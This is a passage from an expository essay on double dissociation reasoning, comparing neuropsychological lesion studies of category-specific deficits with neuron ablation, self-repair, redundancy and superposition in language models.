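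Bullinaria also found an exception to his conclusion. High frequency in training protects an item from damage as regularity does, so frequent irregular items can be about as robust as rare regular ones. He trained a large network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how often the irregular ones appeared. When each irregular item appeared about 30 times as often as each regular one, light damage mostly harmed the regular items and heavy damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. He could also obtain a proper crossover by comparing networks that had lost hidden units with networks that had lost connections.

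He suggests that languages may produce this careful balance by themselves, so it may not be too unnatural to matter. Irregular words tend to become regular or disappear unless people use them often. "Holp", for example, gave way to "helped", while "went" survived. Irregular words are therefore frequent on average, so a test that compares regular with irregular words also compares rare with common ones.

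In 1993 Virginia Marchman reported that damage to a network trained on English past tenses harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. Other researchers had found the reverse, and the result looked like a serious counterexample. But she had presented the irregular verbs up to 15 times as often as the regular ones. Bullinaria reproduced the separation between the two sets of verbs but argued that Marchman had mistaken an effect of frequency for one of regularity.

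### Patients who lost living things

Neuropsychologists have long argued about what to call a separation between knowledge of animals and plants and knowledge of household objects. In *Category Specific Semantic Impairments* (1984), Warrington and Shallice described four people who had partly recovered from herpes simplex encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain. All four could identify inanimate objects much better than living things and foods. Warrington and Shallice tested two of the patients in detail. One, SBY, identified 75 per cent of the objects in pictures but none of the living things. The other, JBR, was asked to define the same items after hearing their names, and he defined 79 per cent of the objects but only 8 per cent of the living things. He described a compass as "tools for telling direction you are going", but he knew nothing about a parrot.

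Warrington and Rosaleen McCarthy described two patients with the opposite pattern after large strokes in the left hemisphere. The researchers named an item aloud and asked the patient to point to the matching picture. One patient, VER, chose correctly for 86 per cent of animals and 96 per cent of flowers, but only 63 per cent of objects. Together with SBY and JBR, these patients showed a double dissociation between living and nonliving things. The straightforward interpretation was that the brain stores the two kinds of knowledge in different places.

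Patients' difficulty recognising living things could have simpler explanations. People handle spoons more often than they see ostriches, pictures of animals tend to be more detailed than pictures of tools, and many animals look alike. If living things are harder for everyone to recognise, these patients might show only a resource artefact. Elaine Funnell and Jean Sheridan reported in 1992 that one patient's apparent category effect disappeared when they used items of equal familiarity. In 1991, Farah and two colleagues had analysed the performance of two head-injured patients with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. They included familiarity, visual complexity, word frequency, similarity to other objects, and whether an item needed a general or a specific name. Whether an item was living still predicted whether the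 patients recognised it.

So careless choice of items produced some of the reported deficits, but probably not all of them. VER showed the opposite pattern and was better at animals than at objects, which general damage would not cause if living things were simply harder. A strict crossover is less certain, because the proof requires both patients to do the same two tasks, and VER pointed to pictures while SBY and JBR had to name or define things.

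Even with those problems solved, the division between living and nonliving things did not fit the patients perfectly. Warrington and Shallice's patients had also lost much of their knowledge of gemstones and fabrics, and one of the patients with the opposite pattern had kept a good knowledge of bridges and windmills. Warrington and her colleagues suggested that the division might instead be between knowledge of how things look and knowledge of what they are for. People tell a leopard from similar animals mainly by how it looks, but a desk from other furniture mainly by what it is for. Damage to visual knowledge would then most impair knowledge of living things, gemstones and fabrics.

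### A network with no categories to lose

Farah and McClelland (1991), in *A Computational Model of Semantic Memory Impairment*, tested this idea in two stages. They first asked 42 students to read dictionary definitions of the living and nonliving things that Warrington and Shallice had used. Half the students underlined every description of how a thing looks, and the other half every description of what it does or is for. The definitions of living things had 7.7 visual descriptions for every functional one, and those of nonliving things had 1.4.

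They then built a network with 24 units for names, 24 for pictures, 60 for visual knowledge and 20 for functional knowledge. No unit represented being alive. The network learned ten "living" and ten "nonliving" items, each a random pattern of activity. The two groups differed only in how many visual and functional units their items used, which followed the ratios from the dictionary. A living item used about 16 visual and 2 functional units on average, and a nonliving item used about 9 and 7.

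After training, they removed units and tested whether the network still matched names with pictures. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to the right item than to any of the other 19.

| Units removed | Living items correct (%) | Nonliving items correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| 60% of visual units | 70 | 88 |
| 80% of visual units | 22 | 80 |
| 99% of visual units | 5 | 73 |
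| 99% of functional units | 100 | 73 |

Removing visual units mainly impaired the network's performance on living things, and removing functional units mainly impaired its performance on nonliving things. Two rows of the table show a crossover, in which a network without 60 per cent of its visual units did better on nonliving items than one without 99 per cent of its functional units (88 against 73 per cent) but worse on living items (70 against 100). The crossover argument correctly implies that the network has two components that damage can affect separately. But a researcher who named them "living things" and "nonliving things" would be wrong about both, because they are the visual and functional units. The same pattern appeared when Farah and McClelland changed the amount of training, the training method or the proportion of visual to functional units.

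One problem for the idea had been that the patients had lost more than their knowledge of what living things look like. JBR would not have needed to know what a parrot looks like to say that people keep parrots as pets. Silveri and Gainotti studied another patient, who identified only 58 per cent of animals from descriptions that did not mention appearance, such as "a farm animal that gives milk". This looks like damage to everything the patient knew about animals, which would be expected if the brain stored that knowledge in one place.

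The network showed a similar loss. After damage to its visual units alone, its functional units also failed to reach the correct pattern, and they did worse for living items. The units keep each other active through their connections. A living item has about two functional units and sixteen visual ones, so when most of the visual units are gone, the functional units no longer receive enough support. A nonliving item keeps more of its support. Damage to visual knowledge in this network therefore also impairs functional knowledge, and does so more for living items, even though the network's design does not separate living from nonliving items.

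This shows that the explanation can work, but not that it is true of the brain. Farah and McClelland built the ratios into the items, so the result depends heavily on whether those ratios are right. They also counted information as functional only if it described what a thing does or is for, which excludes facts such as where an animal lives.

### The case for real categories

Alfonso Caramazza and Jennifer Shelton made the best-known argument against this account in *Domain-Specific Knowledge Systems in the Brain* (1998). They proposed that people evolved specialised systems for recognising animals and plants because identifying predators and food quickly helped their ancestors survive. This would make "animal" a real category in the brain's organisation. They also repeated the dictionary study with instructions to mark every property that was not sensory, and most of the difference between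 living and nonliving things disappeared.

Their main evidence was a patient, EW, who had trouble with animals but did well with other categories, including fruit and vegetables. Farah and McClelland's network predicts that such a patient should have more trouble with the appearance of animals than with other facts about them, and some trouble with the appearance of objects. EW had about equal difficulty with both kinds of fact about animals, and her visual knowledge of other things was normal. Her results therefore fit the theory that knowledge is organized by category better than they fit Farah and McClelland's.

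Malharin and colleagues, drawing on a 2003 review by Caramazza and Bradford Mahon, report that evidence from patients has contradicted most predictions of both theories. Other researchers explain the deficits without dividing knowledge by category or sense. Lorraine Tyler, Helen Moss and their colleagues assume random damage to a single system. In that system, living things share more features, and features that often occur together survive damage better. Malharin and colleagues tentatively propose the opposite for their own network, where overlapping features may have made concrete words more vulnerable. In *Category-specific semantic deficits in focal and widespread brain damage* (1998), Joseph Devlin and his colleagues obtained category deficits from a network after either local damage or the patchy damage typical of Alzheimer's disease, again by giving the categories different types of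 features.

A study of naming offers a closer parallel to the person categories in some neuron taxonomies. In *A Neural Basis for Lexical Retrieval* (1996), Hanna Damasio and her colleagues asked 127 people with brain damage to name famous faces, animals and tools. They scored naming only on items the patient recognised, so a patient who could describe a politician's career but not name the politician counted as having a naming problem. Difficulty naming people was associated with damage to the left temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. Difficulty naming animals was associated with damage further back on the lower side of the lobe, and difficulty naming tools with damage further back still. Brain scans of healthy volunteers pointed to corresponding areas.

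Because lesions and scans agree, this separation is unlikely to be an accident of a few unusual patients, but "person" may still be the wrong name for what the temporal pole does. Naming a famous face requires the name of one individual, while naming a picture of a hammer requires only the name of a kind of thing. Damage to an area that helps people retrieve names of unique things would therefore produce the same result. Daniel Tranel tested this in 2006 with famous landmarks, which are unique but are not people. Patients with damage to the left temporal pole had trouble naming those as well, so "unique thing" seems a better label for that area than "person".

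### Social words and the value of checking

Neuropsychologists now use much stricter checks, as a study of abstract words illustrates. In *Social and emotion dimensional organizations in the abstract semantic space*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) asked whether the brain treats social words, such as "relationship" and "honor", differently from nonsocial ones, such as "direction". They tested 34 Chinese-speaking patients before brain surgery and retested 23 afterwards, which gave 57 sets of results. The patients chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

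Two patients formed the double dissociation. A 67-year-old woman, tested after surgery, got 9 of 19 social items right (47 per cent) and 14 of 16 nonsocial ones (88 per cent). A 50-year-old man, tested before surgery, got 28 of 34 social items right (82 per cent) and 16 of 27 nonsocial ones (59 per cent). The scores cross over by a wide margin, although the woman took a shorter version of the test. Each patient's gap between social and nonsocial scores was unusual compared with those of 28 healthy people, after correction for multiple comparisons.

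To test the result, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on items matched for concreteness and other properties, and then on nouns alone. They also shuffled the category labels 10,000 times and counted how often an arbitrary division of the items gave a gap as large as the real one. This happened in about 2 per cent of shuffles for the woman and 5 per cent for the man. The shuffling directly addresses Juola and Plunkett's concern that damage can split any group of words by chance. But it is less decisive than it sounds, because 23 sets of results showed some impairment, and a gap that arises by chance 5 per cent of the time should appear about once in each direction among 23 sets.

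Finally, Wang and colleagues used each item's rating for how social it was, and controlled for word frequency, concreteness, the characters' stroke count and how closely the words were related. The effect fell just short of the usual threshold for significance in both patients (*p* = 0.066 and 0.054). Of the ten dissociations on social or emotional words that passed the initial test, only three survived all the checks by Wang and colleagues' standard, which accepted these two results.

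Each patient also showed the pattern on only one of two occasions. Before surgery, the woman had done slightly better on social items, with 68 per cent against 63. After surgery, the man's scores were 71 and 63 per cent, and the difference was no longer significant. Surgery can change a patient's abilities, and Wang and colleagues take the woman's change as further evidence that the brain treats the two kinds of word separately. But there were so few items that a handful of different answers could have produced much of that change. The study gives moderate evidence that brain damage can separate these two sets of words, and somewhat weaker evidence that social meaning is the reason.

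### Many names for one separation

McClelland and Lupyan trace this difficulty to the usual reasoning, which starts from "experimenter-defined categories". If a researcher sorts items into two groups and damage affects the groups differently, that is evidence that the damaged part handles *some* property more common in one group than in the other. That property could be the researcher's category, but any other property that tends to go with it predicts the same result. For living things, the candidates have included being alive, being an animal, being unfamiliar, looking complicated, having many visual features and sharing features with similar things.

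Even if a system really is modular, damaging it may not show how to label its modules correctly. *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes* describes a simple electrical system that researchers damaged systematically, and concludes that double dissociations typically do not reveal a system's actual modules. Collecting more dissociations between the same two groups would not help, since it would only confirm that the groups differ.

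Testing items on which the candidate labels disagree does help. Gemstones were informative because they are not alive but people know them mainly by sight, and landmarks because they are unique but not human. Matching the groups for familiarity helps in a similar way, but it rules out only familiarity. Researchers can match items only for properties they have thought of and can measure, so a label that has survived several such tests is still provisional.

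Neuron taxonomies face the same problem with every category, not only with agents such as the dog that broke the window. Locations in English sentences often follow "in" or "at", and expressions of time often contain numbers or the names of months. Neurons that responded only to these surface features could produce the same cross-ablation matrix as neurons for locations and times. Telling the two kinds of neuron apart would require test items that include locations without a preposition and times without a number or a month.

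## How far is switching off a neuron like a brain lesion?

A stroke destroys whatever tissue the blocked artery supplied, and the damage rarely follows the borders of the area a neuropsychologist is studying. The stroke can also cut fibres that pass through the damaged tissue, so a patient can lose an ability because two distant areas no longer communicate, even if both are intact. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* caricatures the lesion method with a neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and picks out the few whose only fault is in their video output.

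Ablation is far more precise than a lesion. It overwrites one number and leaves every other neuron and connection in place. A transformer has no real equivalent of a passing fibre, because the residual stream carries information past a neuron whether or not the neuron is active. But later layers receive a different input after an ablation, as distant brain areas do after a lesion, and this causes most of the difficulties with ablation.

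Researchers can also undo an ablation by running the model again, and then ablate another neuron on the same sentence. Shallice's crossover argument assumes that both patients had the same performance curves before their injuries. Nobody can check this for two people, but it holds for two damaged copies of one model, which were identical before the damage. Recovery is also less of a problem, because an ablated model's weights are fixed and it learns nothing between the damage and the test. The 88 patients in Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, were all more than six months past a stroke, so their brains had had time to reorganise.

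The two methods differ most in the number of cases. Yang and colleagues compared 88 patients with a model that names pictures, which they damaged by adding random noise to its weights. They combined 40 layers, 100 noise settings, 185 pictures and 50 random draws, for 37 million naming attempts. The results from odd-numbered and even-numbered draws agreed almost perfectly. But all these attempts came from one model, whereas each patient had a different brain, and a result can be perfectly repeatable in one model and still be an accident of how that model was trained. Because a model is easy to damage repeatedly, it is also easier to search thousands of lesions for a striking pair, as Juola and Plunkett did deliberately.

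Ablation is better than a lesion on most of these counts, but it has two problems of its own. Researchers have to choose what value to substitute for the neuron's activation, and the rest of the model can compensate for the loss within the same forward pass.

### What goes in the neuron's place?

A lesion removes tissue, but an ablated neuron still needs an activation. If *a*(*x*) is its activation on the input *x*, the main options are:

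- zero ablation: replace *a*(*x*) with 0
- mean ablation: replace *a*(*x*) with [*a*(*x*₁) + … + *a*(*x*ₙ)] / *n*, the average over a reference set of *n* inputs
- resampling ablation: replace *a*(*x*) with *a*(*x*′), the activation on some other input *x*′
- sign-flipping ablation: replace *a*(*x*) with −*a*(*x*)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at words that name an agent and 3 at words that name a patient, and the two kinds of word are equally common in the reference set. On a sentence about an agent, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one is *a* − 3.5, where *a* is the neuron's activation, so the model answers correctly if *a* is above 3.5.

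| Replacement | Activation | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1.5 |
| Resampled from another agent sentence | 5 | 1.5 |
| Mean | 4 | 0.5 |
| Resampled from a patient sentence | 3 | −0.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −3.5 |
| Sign flipped | −5 | −8.5 |

The model seems to need this neuron under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. Under resampling, the neuron can seem necessary or unnecessary, depending on which sentence supplies the new value.

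The disagreement arises because this neuron adds at least 3 times its writer vector to the stream on every natural sentence, and later layers have adapted to that constant. Zeroing the neuron removes the constant along with the information about agents. Every later neuron that reads from this direction then gets an input unlike those it received in training, even on a sentence about arithmetic. Most transformers also rescale the stream before each block reads it, so a large change in one direction alters the relative size of everything else. In a cross-ablation matrix, the neuron could therefore seem to matter for categories it doesn't distinguish.

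Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate the effect of losing a unit's information from the effect of the "noise" added by an abnormal value. They ablated random halves of the units inside the attention blocks of several models. Mistral 7B normally predicted the next token correctly 60 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 48 per cent when the ablated units were set to zero, 50 per cent when they were set to their means, and 51 per cent when they were set to their most common values. With values resampled from random or machine-generated text, it fell to between 18 and 27 per cent. Zeroing did fairly well because most of these units have activations centred on zero, but feed-forward neurons need not behave the same way.

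The mean, rather than zero, can be the abnormal value. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that setting units in ReLU image networks to their means did more damage than setting them to zero. This is probably because ReLU units often output zero. For example, a unit that outputs 0 on nine images and 10 on the tenth has a mean of 1, which it never outputs.

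Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They pair each input *x* with a partner *x*′ that has the opposite answer. With *m* for the midpoint of the two activations and Δ for *a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*), replacing the activation with *v* amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

The intact model is at λ = 1. At λ = 0 the neuron carries no information about which answer is right, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the wrong answer. In the example, *m* is 4 and Δ is −2, so the dose λ is 0 for mean ablation, −1 for the value from a patient sentence, −4 for zero ablation and −9 for the sign flip.

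Swapping in an activation from an opposite-answer input therefore removes the evidence for the right answer and also adds evidence for the wrong one. In the table, removing the information lowers the preference by 1, and the swap lowers it by 2. Ahmad and colleagues report that one or two neurons account for 53 to 57 per cent of four models' ability to tell true statements from false ones, but they measured this with a full swap. If the effect is roughly proportional to the size of the change in activation, removal would reduce that ability by only about half as much.

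A sign flip equals such a swap only when the two activations are mirror images around zero, such as 2 and −2. Otherwise its dose depends on where the neuron's activations lie, which matters for Yona and colleagues' work on entity cells. Even mean ablation has a dose of 0 only on average. If a pair's activations are 4.6 and 4.4, replacing the first with a mean of 4 gives a dose of −5, because the two activations are so close together.

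A test of whether a model uses a neuron's information about agents should replace the neuron's activation with a value that carries none of that information. The mean activation over balanced, closely matched sentences comes closest to this. A result that holds under several replacement values is more convincing than one that depends on a single value.

### Six neurons and the word "an"

The word "an" has to be followed by a word that begins with a vowel sound. Shilov and colleagues found a group of six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote such words, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They zeroed all six on 8,000 texts ending in "an" and measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. The median was 4.99. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's first choice changed from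 "essential" to "crucial". Zeroing six random neurons usually had almost no effect.

They then looked at how the six neurons work together on 100 texts where the group had passed their tests. They zeroed all the other neurons in those six layers, apart from four that influence predictions on texts of many kinds, and tried all 64 combinations of the six.

| Neurons kept, by layer | Mean KL divergence |
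|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| 2, 8, 12 and 13 | 0.65 |
| 14 | 0.68 |
| 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the strongest effect, since keeping only that neuron active lowers the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. Yet removing it from the full group makes little difference. The neurons in layers 5 and 12 can achieve most of the reduction without it, and they match or beat three of the five pairs that include it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting", meaning that each neuron pushes the model towards words with a vowel and only a few of the neurons are needed.

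Researchers who ablated these neurons one at a time would get six null results, and might conclude that none of the six is involved in producing "an". Other groups are much less redundant. In a group that copies words from earlier in the text, removing one neuron in layer 23 raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Such differences in redundancy can create a misleading dissociation. If a model stores only one of two abilities redundantly, single ablations will make that ability look independent of particular neurons and the other look dependent on them, even if both rely on equally specialised groups.

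The subset figures come from a model that had already lost nearly all the other neurons in six layers. They therefore show how well the six neurons can replace each other, not how much an intact model would lose if one of them were zeroed. On the larger sample of texts, zeroing the six alone gave a median divergence of 4.99, but zeroing almost all of the 86,016 neurons in these layers gave only 3.15, so the other neurons don't simply add support. Perhaps some of them make the wrong words more likely once the six are gone.

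### When the rest of the model makes up for the loss

In self-repair, other components change what they contribute after the damage, whereas the redundant neurons in the "an" group were all contributing before it. Most of the evidence for self-repair concerns attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer of the language model Chinchilla 7B led another attention layer to increase its effect. Chinchilla was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot fully explain this compensation. It had been suggested as a cause because it switches off random units during training, which might teach a network to cope with losses. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) found such compensation, or self-repair, on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes. The repair was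 incomplete, varied greatly between texts, and sometimes overshot. They traced part of it to the final rescaling of the residual stream and part to small sets of "anti-erasure" neurons, which normally cancel some of what an attention head writes and cancel less when the head is gone.

Compensation by other heads can be large. In "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Three heads in GPT-2 Small do much of the copying of the right name in such sentences. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one on average, and that removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

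Gong and colleagues also proved that measuring single components in an intact model cannot guarantee finding such backups. A perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation and sensitivity as an irrelevant component, and ablating either alone can have no effect. The two differ only once the main components are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore ranked heads by how much the damage from removing them increased after the first three heads had been removed. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking from the intact model. When the researchers started by removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage, the figure fell to about 40 per cent, slightly worse than guessing.

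It is puzzling that a model should have spare parts for damage it never meets in use. Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has none, and that what looks like a reaction is a counterweight that was there all along. They looked at components that come after the one or two neurons behind a true-or-false verdict, and measured each one's contribution *E* at different doses:

*E*(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the verdict neurons, and γ is the component's response to them. A counterweight has a negative γ. Suppose the verdict neuron contributes 5 to the right answer, and a counterweight with γ = −2 and no contribution of its own subtracts 2, so together they contribute 3. Removing the verdict neuron's signal removes both the 5 and the counterweight's −2, so the observed loss is only 3. This understates the neuron's contribution, even though no other component has become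 active to compensate.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the results at the half doses well, which suggests that the components respond steadily rather than switching on as a backup at some threshold. But these results come from one task, and the researchers chose the components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth. They also found the same pattern in seven of the ten relevant heads they could test in GPT-2 Small.

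Ahmad and colleagues can partly predict the size of γ in an undamaged model by comparing the direction that one component writes with the direction that another reads. This need not contradict the proof about dormant backups, because the proof concerns measurements of one component at a time and their prediction uses a pair.

A November 2026 study suggests that self-repair also depends on the size of the model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used sentences like the one about Mary and John and split the outcome of each ablation exactly:

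harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is what the removed heads had contributed. Release is the effect of other heads suppressing the answer less than before, backup is the net change in all other components, and normalisation is the effect of the final rescaling. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, release restored 0.32 points of the margin and backup 0.51, out of 0.97 in total. Six Pythia models were also compared at an equal deficit of 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, made up for slightly more than the whole deficit, while in the largest, with 12 billion, 0.38 of the 0.5 remained. At least for this task, finding no effect in a small model is particularly weak evidence that the removed heads contributed nothing.

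### Selective units and average accuracy

An ablation can also seem harmless because researchers average over too many kinds of test item. Morcos and colleagues studied networks that classify images, and measured each unit's selectivity as

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for its preferred class and μ_rest its average for all others. The result is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to one class only. They then set units to zero. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a network for ten kinds of object the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so the more selective units mattered less. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selective units might even be harmful, and that studying them could mislead researchers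 about how a network works.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to how much overall accuracy falls when it is removed, but they also measured accuracy for each class. One unit in a network that recognises 365 kinds of place responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Since each class is one of 365, those two losses together lower the average by about a tenth of a point. Across units, removing more selective ones tended to cause a larger loss of accuracy in the worst-affected class.

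The worst of 365 results will look bad partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. The match between the damaged classes and what the units responded to is more persuasive. For example, removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered the network's accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. But *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that the damaged class in these results was not always the one for which the unit was selective, and that gains in other classes could often leave overall accuracy unchanged.

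The class-by-class results of Zhou and colleagues amount to one row of a cross-ablation matrix. Neither they nor Morcos and colleagues could use ablation to find out whether networks need to develop selective units at all, because ablation only tests a network that has already learned to use them. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes testing this by discouraging selectivity during training and measuring how well the network learns without it.

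### What a null result shows

If ablating a neuron has no effect, the rest of the model can give the same answers without it, on those test items and with that replacement value. If the test was sensitive enough to detect a loss, this result counts against the claim that the model needs the neuron to process, for example, agents. It is weak evidence about whether the neuron responds to agents, and it doesn't show that the neuron contributed nothing before the ablation.

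A null result means more if the researchers also removed the neuron together with its likely partners, measured the effect on each category separately, and showed that the same test detects the loss of a component known to matter. Removing the six "an" neurons only one at a time would have missed their effect as a group, and measuring only average accuracy would have missed the bed unit's effect on bedrooms.

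These cautions also apply to apparent successes, because every dissociation includes a null result. If ablating a set of agent neurons harms the model's handling of agents and spares its handling of locations, the neurons might serve only agents, or they might serve both and the model might have backups only for locations. Small off-diagonal values in a cross-ablation matrix are the evidence that neurons serve only one category, but self-repair can also produce them.

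### A transistor for Donkey Kong

A clear effect can be just as misleading. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the processor in early Apple and Atari machines. Engineers understand the chip completely, so any wrong conclusion would be obvious. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". They removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

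Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game when removed. A transistor that only Donkey Kong needs and one that only Space Invaders needs would form a perfect double dissociation, with no noise, no recovery and no doubt about where the damage was, even though the processor has no transistors dedicated to particular games. Its transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, and a game fails if it depends on the missing one. Jonas and Kording call the finding "grossly misleading" and do not expect it to extend to other games.

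They think a game is too complicated a test because it combines many operations, so a failure doesn't reveal which one was lost. They suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor repeated a single mathematical operation. Researchers who test for agent neurons have a similar problem, because completing a sentence about an agent also requires grammar, vocabulary and knowledge of the world. New test items help here too. If a transistor really were only for Donkey Kong, a fourth game that adds numbers in the same way would still run without it.

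### Giving damaged models an aphasia test

In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) used clinical tests for aphasia, the loss of language abilities after brain damage, to study five damaged language models of about a billion parameters. For each lesion, they zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in either an attention or a feed-forward block. Another language model scored the 112,426 outputs from the 2,528 lesions for symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing function words and repetition.

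Damage to feed-forward blocks led to more answers that were vague, formulaic or off-topic, while damage to attention blocks led to relatively more problems with fluency and the form of words. This difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared lesions that caused similar numbers of symptoms, so severity alone is unlikely to explain it. But the difference was small. Unclear meaning, the symptom that shifted most, was only about 2 percentage points more common after feed-forward damage than after the average lesion. Replacing weights with their mean instead of zero gave similar results.

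The damaged models did not closely resemble patients. Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 human responses in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Meaning was unclear in 45 per cent of the human responses and 14 per cent of the models'. Repetition was more common in the models, where 43 per cent of responses got stuck in it, compared with 11 per cent of human responses. Symptoms also occurred together less often in the models. In a smaller sample that speech therapists had labelled, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classic aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

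In a model with 7 billion parameters, damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The apparent conflict with what Gupta and colleagues found may arise because they compared models after an equal loss, whereas damaging one layer may remove a smaller share of what a larger model relies on.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports much closer matches to human aphasia. Its method searches for a set of attention heads whose removal makes a model tell a story or explain a recipe as a patient would, as judged by a classifier trained on patients' speech. The search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia, and human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the answers. Searches guided by similarity to patients' transcripts, or by other statistics from them, succeeded in only 2 to 10 combinations.

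Both results can be true, because Roll and colleagues describe what lesions typically do, while the search looks for unusual ones. Lesioning some set of heads can produce speech like that of Broca's aphasia, but this doesn't show that those heads serve grammar, just as a striking pair among Juola and Plunkett's thousand lesions didn't show that nouns and verbs have separate routes. The sets for different types of aphasia also overlapped considerably, so many heads would need more than one label.

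## What happens to the test when one neuron serves many concepts?

Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) describes the most famous polysemantic neuron, a unit in an image-recognition network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers who ablated it and tested only cats and dogs would probably call it a cat neuron. If they also tested cars, they would find that car recognition got worse too, which doesn't fit the label. How often this happens in language models depends on why neurons respond to several things.

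### More concepts than neurons

Superposition is the best-known explanation. To show that it can occur, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Each number stood for a feature, or property of the input. In one experiment, the network had to compress five features into two numbers. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but when they were rare, it kept more by letting them share the space.

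As a simpler example with invented numbers, suppose a network stores two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, in the single number *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, then restores the first as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*). If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0, then *h* is 0.8 and the network correctly restores 0.8 and 0. Without ReLU, it would restore 0.8 and −0.8. If *x*₁ is 0.8 and *x*₂ is 0.5, then *h* is 0.3 and the network restores 0.3 and 0, because the features interfere. But if each feature independently occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, both occur together in only 0.01 per cent, so interference adds little to the average error.

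In a large model, features in superposition would be directions spread over many neurons and nearly at right angles to each other. If several concepts are each spread evenly over the same 100 neurons, ablating one neuron removes about 1 per cent of each concept. Ablating single neurons would then produce only small effects and no dissociation.

The toy networks show that superposition is possible, but not how common it is in language models. Elhage and colleagues chose the features in these networks, and they say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Their basic toy network also applies no activation function to the compressed numbers, so they wouldn't normally call those numbers neurons.

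### Mixed neurons without superposition

Even a model with plenty of neurons can have polysemantic ones if its features don't line up with single neurons. Suppose concepts A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, and two neurons have activations *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Later layers can recover both concepts exactly by adding the activations to get 2*a* and subtracting them to get 2*b*. Zeroing either neuron halves the signal for both concepts, so there is no dissociation, even though the model keeps A and B distinct. Researchers could still separate the concepts by removing a direction instead of a neuron. Removing the direction in which both activations increase equally would erase A and spare B.

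A compositional code, in which the combination of active neurons carries the meaning, can mislead in the opposite way. Three neurons that are each on or off have eight combinations, so they can identify eight people. Suppose Ann's code is 100, with only the first neuron on, and Ben's is 010. Zeroing the first neuron changes Ann's code to 000, which belongs to someone else, and leaves Ben's unchanged. Zeroing the second neuron does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation between Ann and Ben, even though each neuron is on for four of the eight people. Only a test that included more of the eight would reveal this.

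### Six neurons and two concepts

A double dissociation can arise in an ordinary code. In the following constructed example, six neurons all contribute to both concepts, and their contributions add up.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 18 |
| Contribution to B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 18 |

Removing neurons 1 and 2 removes 9 of A's 18 units (50 per cent) and 3 of B's (17 per cent). Removing neurons 5 and 6 reduces A by 17 per cent and B by 50 per cent. The two lesions form a double dissociation and also meet Shallice's stricter condition of a crossover. Yet, as in Davies's system of two shared modules, nothing here is dedicated to either concept. The neurons have no obvious dividing point either, because they form a gradient and the middle two serve both concepts equally.

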